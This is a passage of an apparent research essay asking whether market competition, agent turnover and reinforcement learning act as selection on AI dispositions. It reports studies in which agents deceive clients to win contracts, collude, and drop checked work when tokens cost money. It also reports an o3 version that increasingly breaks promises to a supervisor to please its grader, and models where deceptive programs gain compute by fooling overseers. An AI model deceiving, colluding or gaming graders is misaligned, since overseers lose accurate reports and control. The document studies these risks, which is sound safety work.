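The small number of lineages also limits what competition can determine about them. Choosing one lineage out of eight conveys at most three bits of information, or the answers to three yes-or-no questions. Yudkowsky applies the same arithmetic to animals in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has eliminated seven-eighths of the children, which is three bits. He estimates the actual pressure among mammals at around one bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection.

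The argument goes back to Robert Worden's 1995 paper *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, which put the usual rate at a small fraction of a bit per generation. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a much higher figure for some populations. He calculated that a population gains at most about one bit per generation without sex, but that sex, which reshuffles genes, can raise the gain to about the square root of the number of genes, or about 100 bits for 10,000 genes. This higher figure assumes that each gene adds to fitness independently, which is rarely true of real organisms. A LessWrong summary of the debate also suggests that Worden's result may depend on extra conditions, since the results of a computer simulation did not seem to match it.

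Real markets convey much less than three bits, because they rarely eliminate seven rivals out of eight. The shift in enterprise spending between 2023 and 2025, when Anthropic more than tripled its share, amounts to about 0.6 bits. This figure is the relative entropy between the two years' market shares, a standard measure of how far a distribution has moved, with all the smaller companies treated as one. Two years of intense competition therefore specified less about the models than one yes-or-no answer can, and that had to cover price, coding ability and reliability as well as honesty and every other disposition.

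One bit is still enough to choose between a model that flatters and one that doesn't, if buyers care mostly about that. The limit is a stronger objection to the idea that market competition could build a complicated strategy for seeking control. At three bits per generation, the most generous case, eight generations supply 24 bits. That is enough to pick one design out of about 17 million, but far too few to specify the behaviour of a model with billions of parameters.

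*No Speed Limit For Evolution* points out that Worden's limit rises with the logarithm of the selection pressure and that some organisms face enormous pressure. It also objects that Worden apparently ignores culture and genetic engineering. Both points apply to AI. A company that tests a thousand candidate versions of a model and releases one makes a selection of about ten bits, compared with at most three bits when customers choose among eight competitors. Companies also combine features from different rivals, much as sex reshuffles genes. The three-bit limit therefore applies only to customers' choices among finished lineages.

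### The much larger population of derivatives

There are far more models below the frontier. Hugging Face held 1.86 million when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied it in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Many were derived from a recorded parent model, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), adding an adapter, or quantising it (storing its parameters less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware). Merging two parents was less common.

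The family trees vary widely in shape. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tuned, and only two of the fine-tuned ones had children of their own. Some other lines of descent were nearly 40 generations deep. Hugging Face began recording creation dates in March 2022, so a line that deep averaged a month or less per generation if it started after that. A disposition with a 10% advantage per generation would grow from 1% of a population to 31% in 40 generations.

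Few lines get nearly that far. Among fine-tuned models, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 parent-child pairs but only 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child. Most families spread outwards from one popular model, with many children and few grandchildren. The ten largest families grew along an S-curve, slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off. A favoured variant spreads through a population along the same curve, but so does any new product that people learn about by word of mouth, so the shape alone isn't evidence of selection.

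The effective population is also much smaller than 1.86 million. The same counts include about 120 million pairs of siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent), so the average fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings. Two fine-tuned models picked at random have about a 1 in 152 chance of sharing a parent, the same chance as if 152 equally popular models had produced them all. For estimating drift, the effect of chance on which models spread, the population is therefore closer to 150 than to a million. A 10% advantage would still matter in a population of that size, since N × s (population size times advantage) is about 15, but a 1% advantage would often be lost to chance. The estimate pools several years of models, and some parents' large share of the fine-tuned models must reflect developers choosing better parents rather than luck.

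Laufer and colleagues also compared the labels attached to each model, such as its licence, languages and task, and found that members of a family were much more alike than random pairs. But siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would produce the reverse, because each child would differ from the parent by one set of random changes, while two siblings would differ from each other by two. The children must instead have changed in similar ways, as when two developers each fine-tune the same multilingual model for English.

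The direction of these changes was consistent. About 15% of children had a different licence from their parent, and 84% of those changes followed a single ordering of the 20 most common licences, broadly from restrictive to permissive. Some children dropped conditions that the parent's licence apparently required them to keep. About 23% of children had a different task from their parent. Descendants supported fewer languages, increasingly only English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

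Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products or developers' preference for openness. In the Price equation's terms, however, most of what they measured is change through transmission. If every fine-tuned child of a multilingual model supports only English, English-only models become more common even if all models have equally many children. The trend toward shorter documentation may be even less meaningful, because it partly reflects the default settings of popular tools. About 30% of derivatives had documentation with wording that suggested software had written it.

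The labels also don't directly measure disposition. If models lost a disposition as often as they changed licences, only 44% of descendants would still have it after five generations, and models that kept it would need an advantage of about 18% per generation to maintain their share. Behaviour could well be inherited more faithfully, because a derivative begins with its parent's parameters, while a developer can change a licence by editing one line. A quantised copy should behave almost exactly like its parent, so it adds almost nothing to the number of variants.

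Derivatives matter less if few people use them, and the evidence on their use is mixed. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March 2026. Yet four groups of models from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 69.5% of the AI spending that Kharazian tracked in October. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* also shows no sign that either company is losing customers to cheaper Chinese models. Much of the open-model traffic goes to original releases such as Kimi K3 rather than to derivatives, although nobody has published the proportion.

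## Whether fast turnover among AI agents adds up to selection

If any AI systems go through many generations, agents probably do. Developers need months to train a frontier model, but an owner can set up an agent in minutes and drop it just as quickly.

### How many agents there are and how long they last

Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for managing them, between May and mid-November 2026. The figure includes agents built on other companies' platforms, such as Salesforce and Amazon. A registered agent may be idle, and thousands may share the same instructions.

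The market-research firm IDC instead counts agents in active use, and its *Agent Adoption* (2025) forecasts more than a billion of them by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. That implies about 25 million in 2025 and, if the growth rate is constant, about 63 million in 2026. IDC includes agents built into other software, stand-alone agents, agents that customers configure with little or no code, and agents custom-built for one company.

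The most detailed figures on lifespan come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) followed 15,082 accounts there and found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last action. About 24% of accounts lasted a day, and 13% lasted three days. *Form Without Function* (2026) excluded more than half of the accounts it observed because they had done too little. It found that 92.7% of the remaining 53,809 had become inactive before the observation period ended.

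Both figures probably overstate how quickly agents disappear. The data cover only a short period for accounts that joined late, and an agent that stops posting on Moltbook may still answer its owner's email. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for business agents, which companies pay to build and probably keep longer.

Two and a half minutes is about a hundredth of the time one generation of bacteria took in Lenski's flasks. But these departures may have had little to do with selection. An owner who gets bored after one post removes the agent regardless of how it behaved, and the next owner to join may never have seen that agent.

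### Many workers on one model

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group of agents that found the solution had about 10,000 members working at once. They all ran on one unreleased model, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also reports, so they were instances of a single design rather than 10,000 competing ones.

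The agents weren't all identical. OpenAI gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later it used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to others. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about the Euler equations, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then took agents off other problems, gave them the Euler solution and set them to work on Navier–Stokes.

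This project involved selection among ideas for a proof. Good ideas reached more agents and poor ones went no further, at least a couple of times in the 88 hours the agents took. A disposition could in principle have spread along with the ideas. If one group had habitually exaggerated its progress, for example, its notes might have looked more useful than they were and reached more agents. But the final proof had to pass a computer check, so exaggeration couldn't have helped a group for long.

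Counting variants in a whole economy is harder. Suppose that, of a million agents, half run on a vendor's default instructions and the other half each run on different instructions written by their owners. There are then about half a million different sets of instructions, but two agents picked at random have a one in four chance of sharing theirs, the same as if there were only four equally common variants. The vendor can also change the default instructions for every agent that uses them in one update, without any customer choosing between the old instructions and the new ones.

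IDC finds that the agents businesses use most widely today are those built into applications. The software company normally writes these agents' instructions, so this part of the market probably has far fewer variants than agents. But IDC expects agents that customers configure to be the most numerous kind by 2030. If so, the number of variants could grow even faster than the number of agents, as long as customers do more than add their company's name to a template.

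### When replacement becomes a generation

Suppose a company retires a tenth of its AI sales agents every week and sets up each replacement from the same template. Half of the original agents are gone within seven weeks, but selection has had no effect, because the replacements are the same whichever agents failed. For the turnover to produce generations, the agents must differ in their prompts, memories or tools, those differences must affect which agents the company keeps, and new agents must inherit something from the ones that did well. A manager who copies the best-selling agent's instructions into next week's agents meets all three requirements without any special technology.

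Rana and Singh propose a fuller test, which asks whether a system of agents contains a working evolutionary loop. They would check for five properties:

- agents can copy themselves or start new instances without a person
- prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist and pass to successors
- something varies them, such as rewriting, further training or merging
- rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales, survival or the evasion of controls favour some versions over others
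- the agents can act on the outside world, for example through a browser, cloud services, robots or an organisation's own procedures.

Of the five properties, persistence, variation and selection pressure correspond to Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The other two, autonomous copying and access to the outside world, would make that evolution hard to stop. A company's sales agents could therefore evolve in the breeder scenario with only the first three properties, whereas the ecosystem scenario needs all five.

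Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and adapters. Microsoft's registry already shows who owns an agent, where it came from and which tools it uses. A lineage record would also show which earlier agent each agent's instructions came from. Without that information, researchers can count the agents in a registry of 50 million but can't tell whether successful ones leave more successors.

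The time it takes to tell which agents are better also limits the speed of selection. IDC's forecast for 2029 works out to about 217 actions per agent per day. Suppose one agent succeeds at 50% of its actions and another at 55%. An owner would need about 1,560 results from each, or about a week's work, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An owner who replaces agents every day has more turnover but often keeps the worse one by mistake. This estimate assumes that somebody can check the result of each action by the end of the day.

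Automatic scoring removes much of this delay. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes experiments that breed agent designs for 40 generations without changing the underlying models. A program scores each design, and a rule picks parents based on their scores and how many offspring they already have. These are real generations, but the researchers chose the tasks and the rule.

### Selection in a simulated market

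The clearest test of whether agents can evolve through ordinary commercial failure is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026). The experiment used populations of 20 agents that all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent gets before any task.

In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem, multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but they paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. An agent therefore broke even in the first market if it was right 80% of the time, and in the second if it used 100 tokens per answer.

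Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. The experimenters' program replaced each one by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rules. The agents also got no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't plan to do well in the market. Any adaptation had to come from which prompts survived and how Claude rewrote them.

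To separate these two influences, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition without money. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. The team ran each condition ten times.

| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
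| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Times the population was replaced in 25 rounds | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Founding agents with descendants at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

With 20 agents and 25 rounds, the number of times the population was replaced is the number of agents replaced per round times 25, divided by 20. On this measure, agents went from mostly wrong to nearly always right in about one replacement of the population. Where tokens cost money, they went from sometimes right to nearly always wrong in about two and a half replacements.

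That is far fewer than Boudry's thousands of generations, but the agents had much less to evolve. Claude could already do the sums quite well if it wrote out its working, and a prompt only had to encourage or discourage this. By the end, successful prompts in the first market told agents to double-check their calculations, while some in the second told them to stay silent. The result supports the shorter count for dispositions that a model can already express, but it provides no evidence about how long selection would need to produce a new ability.

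Some of the change may also have come from selection among the founders. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026), which tests ways of combining system prompts, notes that a population's average can rise simply because selection removes its worst starting members. Its stricter criterion is whether the population outperforms its best starting member. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, all the final agents descended from a single founder, as expected if a founder with an unusually terse prompt began with an advantage. But the descendants carried rewritten prompts, so selection among the founders and new variation probably both contributed.

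### How much of the change was selection

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, where agents gained nothing by being right. The rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.117), but it is too large to ignore. Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate when asked to vary them, and more elaborate prompts lead agents to show more working and get more sums right. In the Price equation, this would count as change through transmission.

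Prompt rewriting probably explains only a small part of the improvement in the market that fined errors. That market replaced 0.74 agents per round, compared with 2 in the neutral condition, so Claude had fewer chances to rewrite prompts. If the improvement in the neutral condition was proportional to the number of rewritten prompts, rewriting would account for about 11 of the 57 points. Final accuracy was also significantly higher than in the neutral condition. Token use was not significantly higher, so rewriting could explain its increase from 312 to 443.

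In the market that charged for tokens, selection cut token use by almost half, despite whatever tendency Claude had to elaborate. The average agent still used 160 tokens to earn 100 units, so token use might have fallen further if the runs had gone on.

The fall in accuracy is the more worrying result, since nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82, because a model that writes out its working uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes. Selection for answers that used fewer tokens therefore also selected for wrong ones. This link is direct, unlike the doubtful side effects in the fox experiment, and it appeared in all three conditions.

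A market like this would not survive long if its customers checked the answers. Arithmetic is easy to check, so an agent that was wrong nine times out of ten would soon lose its contracts. Pilgrim and colleagues make the narrower point that in some domains nobody can check the work, or nobody does. For example, a company that pays agents to summarise long documents knows how many tokens it paid for but may never learn what a summary left out.

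The experiment is artificial in other ways. It used one model and one kind of task, and the team adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the instruction for rewriting prompts in a pilot study. The agents never interacted. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that the design resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. A real company often doesn't know which of its rivals' agents are most profitable and usually can't read those agents' prompts, so retention between companies would be much weaker than in this market. Within one company, though, a manager can see the profits and the prompts.

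The calendar time depends on how long a round lasts. If a company reviewed its agents' accounts monthly, 25 rounds would take about two years. With daily reviews, they would take less than four weeks, provided that a day's results bankrupted the same share of agents as a month's.

### Cooperation and selfishness under selection

In an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had populations of 12 agents play a donor game instead of doing sums. In each round, one member of a pair could give some of its resources to the other, which received twice that amount. All the agents end up with more if they all give, but each does better by keeping its own resources while others give. Agents could see how generous their partner had recently been, so an agent known for giving little could receive less.

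In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, the richer half of a population of AI agents survived after each generation's 12 rounds. Six new agents then joined, and each wrote its own strategy after reading the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, enough new agents joined to replace the population four and a half times. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models current in 2024. Only the populations using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. Those using Gemini 1.5 Flash did not reliably improve, and those using GPT-4o became slightly less generous.

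Even with Claude, cooperation grew in only three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they suggest that small initial differences can determine whether cooperation grows in such a population.

It is also unclear how much of the increase came from selection. In the best Claude run, the newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Claude may have been adding generosity each time it wrote a new strategy. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, and Pilgrim and colleagues added their neutral condition partly to address this problem. The agents in the donor game also knew that the best-performing half would survive,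 so they could plan for it.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated selection in a much larger population. They asked three models to write strategies for three games in which private and common interests conflict, with instructions to be either selfish or collective-minded. They then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that had one of these set-ups. Users could copy the set-up of a randomly chosen user. The simulations ran for 2,000 generations.

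When users played in groups of 64, selfish set-ups made up 81% to 91% of the population by the end, depending on the game, and the groups achieved 4% to 23% of the possible gain in total welfare. In groups of four, collective-minded set-ups kept a share of 18% to 56%, and the groups achieved 57% to 91% of the possible gain. Small groups probably protect cooperation because some happen to contain only cooperators, and those groups do very well.

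These simulations also show that turnover is a poor measure of selection. Under the copying rule, a user copies an equally successful peer half of the time. If the peer does better by a tenth of the possible range, the probability rises only to 52.5%. In each generation, about half of the users therefore copy someone, but a set-up with that lead gains only about 5% on its rival. It would need roughly 190 generations to go from 1% of users to 99%, although the first two generations alone would include about as many acts of copying as there are users.

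Willis and colleagues say their analysis shows where selection leads, not how long a real population would take to get there. If users reconsidered their set-up once a month, 2,000 generations would take 167 years. The model also leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, which would slow selection. Its most useful result for the near future is probably the difference between small and large groups, because many assistants already share websites and online services with thousands of others.

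### What survives a change of model

Instructions that work on one model may not work on the next, and developers using Vercel's gateway move half of their traffic off a model within about six weeks. Suppose a set of instructions has a 10% advantage per generation and is initially used by 1% of agents. In those six weeks, it would reach about 36% of agents with a new generation every day, but only 1.8% with a new generation every week. If the instructions then worked differently on the new model, their advantage could shrink or reverse.

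*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) gives an idea of how large such differences can be. It asked newer models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. It then simulated selection in populations of 12 and compared the results with those from an earlier study of older models.

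When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, chance alone would have led aggression to take over in 67% of runs. It took over in 66% of runs with strategies by ChatGPT-4o, but in only 22% with those by GPT-5.4 Mini, which the study treats as the successor. For Claude Sonnet, the rate fell from 36% with version 3.5 to 12% with version 4.6. An instruction to be aggressive could therefore do about as well as chance predicts on one model and much worse on the next.

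The change doesn't always favour cooperation. When random errors flipped 10% of the moves, aggression took over in 60% of runs with the newer Claude, compared with 41% with the older one. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. If that holds more widely, customers who upgrade within the same company will preserve more of their agents' dispositions than those who switch companies. But the comparison covers successive models from only two companies, and one of the pairs consists of a full-sized model and a smaller one.

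Some inherited material should survive a change of model better than the rest. A plain instruction such as "answer as briefly as possible" means much the same to any capable model, but a phrase that exploits a quirk of one model may do nothing in another. Tools and stored memories can also carry over. OpenAI switched its Navier–Stokes agents to a further-trained version of their model partway through, and the work continued. A habit that comes from the old model itself, and that nothing in the prompt or memory supports, can't be passed to the new model in these ways.

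### Agents that rewrite themselves

Several widely discussed studies of "self-evolving" agents involve no selection among agents. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each agent had private information about its real abilities, and a client, played by GPT-4o, chose a winner based only on what the bidders wrote. Each agent then reviewed the contest and rewrote its own instructions once.

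After that single revision, agents given neither permission to deceive nor instructions about honesty won 37% of their contests, up from 6%, on average across the six models tested. The share of their turns containing deception rose from 48% to 63%. But they had told at least one falsehood in 88% of sessions before the revision, so it mostly increased a behavior they already showed.

Ying and colleagues' experiment shows that an agent can become more deceptive without any generations passing. Each agent revised its own instructions once, and none multiplied or disappeared. The experiment therefore doesn't test their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. A single revision is also too few to show where repeated revision would lead.

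*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in agents that didn't rewrite their instructions. The agents could solve mathematical problems either by reasoning alone or with a tool, which cost more but was more reliable on hard problems. Their prompts contained a growing record of earlier problems, which were easy enough to solve without the tool. One model that the team had trained to use the tool did so on 57% of hard problems at first, but on only 17% after five rounds. Its accuracy on those problems fell from 59% to 45%. The model's parameters didn't change, so deleting the record should restore much of the original behaviour.

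*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats changes to a single model during training as development and uses "selection" only for competition between lineages. The same distinction applies to an agent that revises its prompt or learns from its record. A person who becomes more cynical at work has changed, but the population has evolved only if cynics have more successors or imitators than others do.

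A second experiment by Han and colleagues comes closer to this. In each round, eight agents decided whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough of them joined in. All eight could then see what the others had done and the results. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion became more common over three rounds, even among agents whose training had made them reluctant at first. When it took six or eight, early failures discouraged it. No agent was replaced, but a practice could spread through imitation because it had succeeded, which is a form of cultural selection. It is hard to tell how much the agents imitated each other, though, because all eight ran on the same model and read the same history, so each could have reached the same conclusion independently.

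Agents that revise themselves could also produce new variants for selection to act on. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one uninterrupted run. If owners copied the versions that earned the most, the copies would inherit the changes an agent had made to itself, much as Müller and colleagues expect. The changes that spread would then depend on what the owners rewarded and how they steered the revisions. In the bidding experiment, agents running on Gemini won every contest after Ying and colleagues told them to revise their instructions towards honesty, although about 40% of their turns still contained some deception.

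## Whether design and training can do the work of many generations

Lenski's bacteria needed 31,000 generations to start feeding on citrate, partly because mutations are small, random and rare. AI systems may not be limited in this way. A system that designs its own successor can change everything about it at once, and developers can change a model's dispositions during training, before it faces any competition. Either process could make generation counts from biology a poor guide to AI.

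### When each system designs the next

Harris modelled the first process. In standard population genetics, lineages move among similar genotypes, and a later mutation can undo an earlier one. Harris replaces this with a branching tree of programs. Each program designs successors with fixed probabilities that depend only on the program itself. Humans can't choose what it designs, but they decide how much computing power its successors get, and that amount is the program's fitness. No branch leads back to an earlier program, because there are too many possible programs for that to happen by chance. The number of possible programs that would fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

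In this model, a program's own fitness is a poor predictor of its long-term success, because its successors may be much better or worse than it is. Harris therefore uses the lineage exponent, which is the long-run average factor by which a program's descendants, taken together, multiply each generation. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. B has the higher lineage exponent despite its lower fitness, so its descendants eventually outnumber A's.

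| Generations | Size of A's lineage | Size of B's lineage | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 53% |
| 10 | 3 | 57.7 | 95% |

A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5, so B's lineage takes over. A developer who compared the two programs after one generation would have preferred A.

A fitter AI lineage takes over by the same arithmetic as a fitter strain of bacteria. Harris proves that the lineage with the higher exponent eventually gains on the other at least as fast as the odds formula predicts for any advantage smaller than the difference between their exponents. If one lineage grows by 10% per generation and the other stays level, the first needs about 96 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population. Redesign saves generations only if it produces bigger differences in fitness or supplies traits that would otherwise have to evolve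 through selection.

Design could both speed up selection and limit later generations. In one of Harris's examples, a program with fitness 1 is equally likely to design a successor with fitness 1.5 or 0.5, and each later redesign changes fitness by half as much as the one before. The better successor's lineage grows from 50% of the population to about 96% in three generations. After that one bad redesign, the worse successor's descendants can approach a fitness of 1 but never exceed it.

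### Why fitness can fall, and what locking adds

Average fitness can fall in this model because a program's successors need not be as good as the program itself. In the simplest case, each program designs only one successor, which is slightly worse. The decline never stops because there are no competing programs for selection to act on. Organisms face a milder version of this problem. Experiments with viruses have confirmed that a genotype that reproduces fast can still lose out to a slower one if most of its offspring carry harmful mutations.

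Harris shows that fitness will rise if the model includes η-locking, a condition that gives every program at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which then copies itself unchanged forever. This prevents a good design from being lost when its successors are worse. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges on the highest level that any program in the tree can reach, and nearly the whole population ends up close to that level.

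A weaker condition requires only that each program has a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees that the long-run growth factor per generation is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 2, the minimum is 0.2, so the population could still shrink by 80% every generation.

A company could imitate locking by running every old version unchanged alongside its successors. AI companies mostly retire models after a year or two instead, but they can return to an old design if a new one fails. The worst declines in Harris's model therefore seem unlikely while people are watching the results.

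The convergence theorem describes what happens as generations continue without end, but gives no number of generations. It holds whether the best design appears in the fifth generation or the five-billionth, so Hendrycks can't use it to show that selection will act soon, nor can Boudry use it to show that selection will take thousands of generations. Convergence also doesn't guarantee safety, since having almost all programs be good isn't enough if a single bad one could cause a catastrophe.

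### When deception adds to fitness

Harris also considers programs that gain computing power partly by being useful and partly by deceiving the people who allocate it. Harris adds the two contributions together and assumes that deceptive programs are neither better nor worse at designing useful successors. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population converges on the highest possible fitness, which requires as much usefulness and deception as possible. If usefulness can contribute up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 1, average fitness approaches 11, while an honest population could reach at most 10.

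This result holds however small the gain from deception, but the smaller the gain, the longer it takes. If an honest program earns 10 units and an equally useful one earns an extra unit by deception, the deceptive program has a 10% advantage. Deceptive programs would then go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 96 generations. If deception earned only a tenth of a unit, they would need about 924. The advantage also shrinks as programs become more useful. If usefulness earned 20 units and deception still earned 1, deceptive programs would need about 188 generations.

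Harris suggests using objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined task, to allocate computing power, because a program gains nothing by fooling people if they don't decide how much it gets. Programs could still exploit flaws in the test. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes another problem. An automated scorer that checks only whether an agent finished its task rewards finishing even when a human judge would have wanted the agent to stop. So objective tests may remove the penalty for harming people along with the reward for deceiving them.

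Harris acknowledges that the model is very simple. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions, or adjust their designs in response to rivals or people. They also can't merge or borrow code, although AI developers do both constantly. Boudry and Friederich expect such borrowing to weaken selection. The model also leaves out luck, because it tracks average shares of computing power. With only about eight frontier lineages, luck could easily outweigh a 10% advantage from deception.

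### Selection among answers during training

Harris counts one generation each time a system produces a successor. Developers can change a model's behaviour a great deal within one generation through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores. In a common version, the model produces several answers to the same question, and a test program, another AI model or a person scores them. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The process repeats with new questions.

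At each training step, a model's possible answers compete with each other, but AI systems do not, because only one model exists. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation describes this competition exactly. An answer's probability corresponds to its share of a population, and the factor by which an update changes that probability corresponds to the answer's relative fitness. The transmission term is zero for any trait that can be read from the answer alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so all change in such a trait counts as selection.

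These selection rounds can be very fast. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run that produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, or about 40 a second. Reflection, an AI company, borrowed an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours would spread:

change in log-odds per batch ≈ c × g × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, g is how many standard deviations its scores are above those of the alternatives, and c is a constant for the training method. The team estimated c from a single run, then used the same approach to predict score gains across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. A simpler prediction, based on the best score the model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46.

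Rare behaviours spread much more slowly under this equation than under the odds formula. In the odds formula, a variant's log-odds rise by the same amount every generation. In training, a behaviour gains only when it appears in the model's attempts, so a rare one has few chances to gain. If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts in 0.1% of attempts takes about five times as long to reach 99% as one that starts in 1%. Under the odds formula, it takes only 25% longer.

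Developers can get around this slow start by adding the behaviour first. Reflection's model rarely admitted that it didn't know an answer, so the team trained it on examples, about two-thirds of which were such admissions. This supplied in one step a behaviour that selection might have taken a very long time to produce, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen it. Of the questions the model declined at a low reasoning setting, it answered 41% wrongly at a high setting before reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards.

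Training can also reduce variation. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) finds that a model can become less likely to use a correct but unusual strategy as it concentrates on strategies that work more generally.

### Traits that nobody asked for

Soubki and colleagues' main experiment shows how quickly training can produce an unwanted disposition. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each question came with an answer suggested by another person, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates and 12,800 practice answers, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The suggestions in that test hardly influenced models trained with less reliable suggestions or none.

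Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking because agreement wasn't part of the reward. But agreeing was itself a good way to earn the reward when suggestions were usually right, so it resembles a shortcut more than hitchhiking. Their simulation is a clearer example of hitchhiking. They gave some answers a trait that had no effect on the score but was more common among good answers, and the trait spread as training favoured those answers. It declined when it was more common among bad answers.

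The most worrying evidence of this kind concerns models that learn to pursue the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

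The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during a single training run. In 14 other coding tests, which used harmless differences in style, the models also sided with the grader more as training continued. Their responses to disagreements between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed much less, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

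The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and it may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result by comparing versions of Olmo 3, a fully documented open model, from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This might be because OpenAI probably trained o3 on many more tasks and for much longer, but two models are too few to tell.

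A model that seeks reward doesn't have to cheat. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that notices it could rig its tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly. It would get the same score as a model that never considered cheating, so selection by score can't separate the two. Where the grader makes mistakes, the reward-seeking model may score higher.

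### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the causes of harmful traits. *Physics of RL* proposes that variety in training is one such pressure, with more variety making a model more likely to become reward-seeking.

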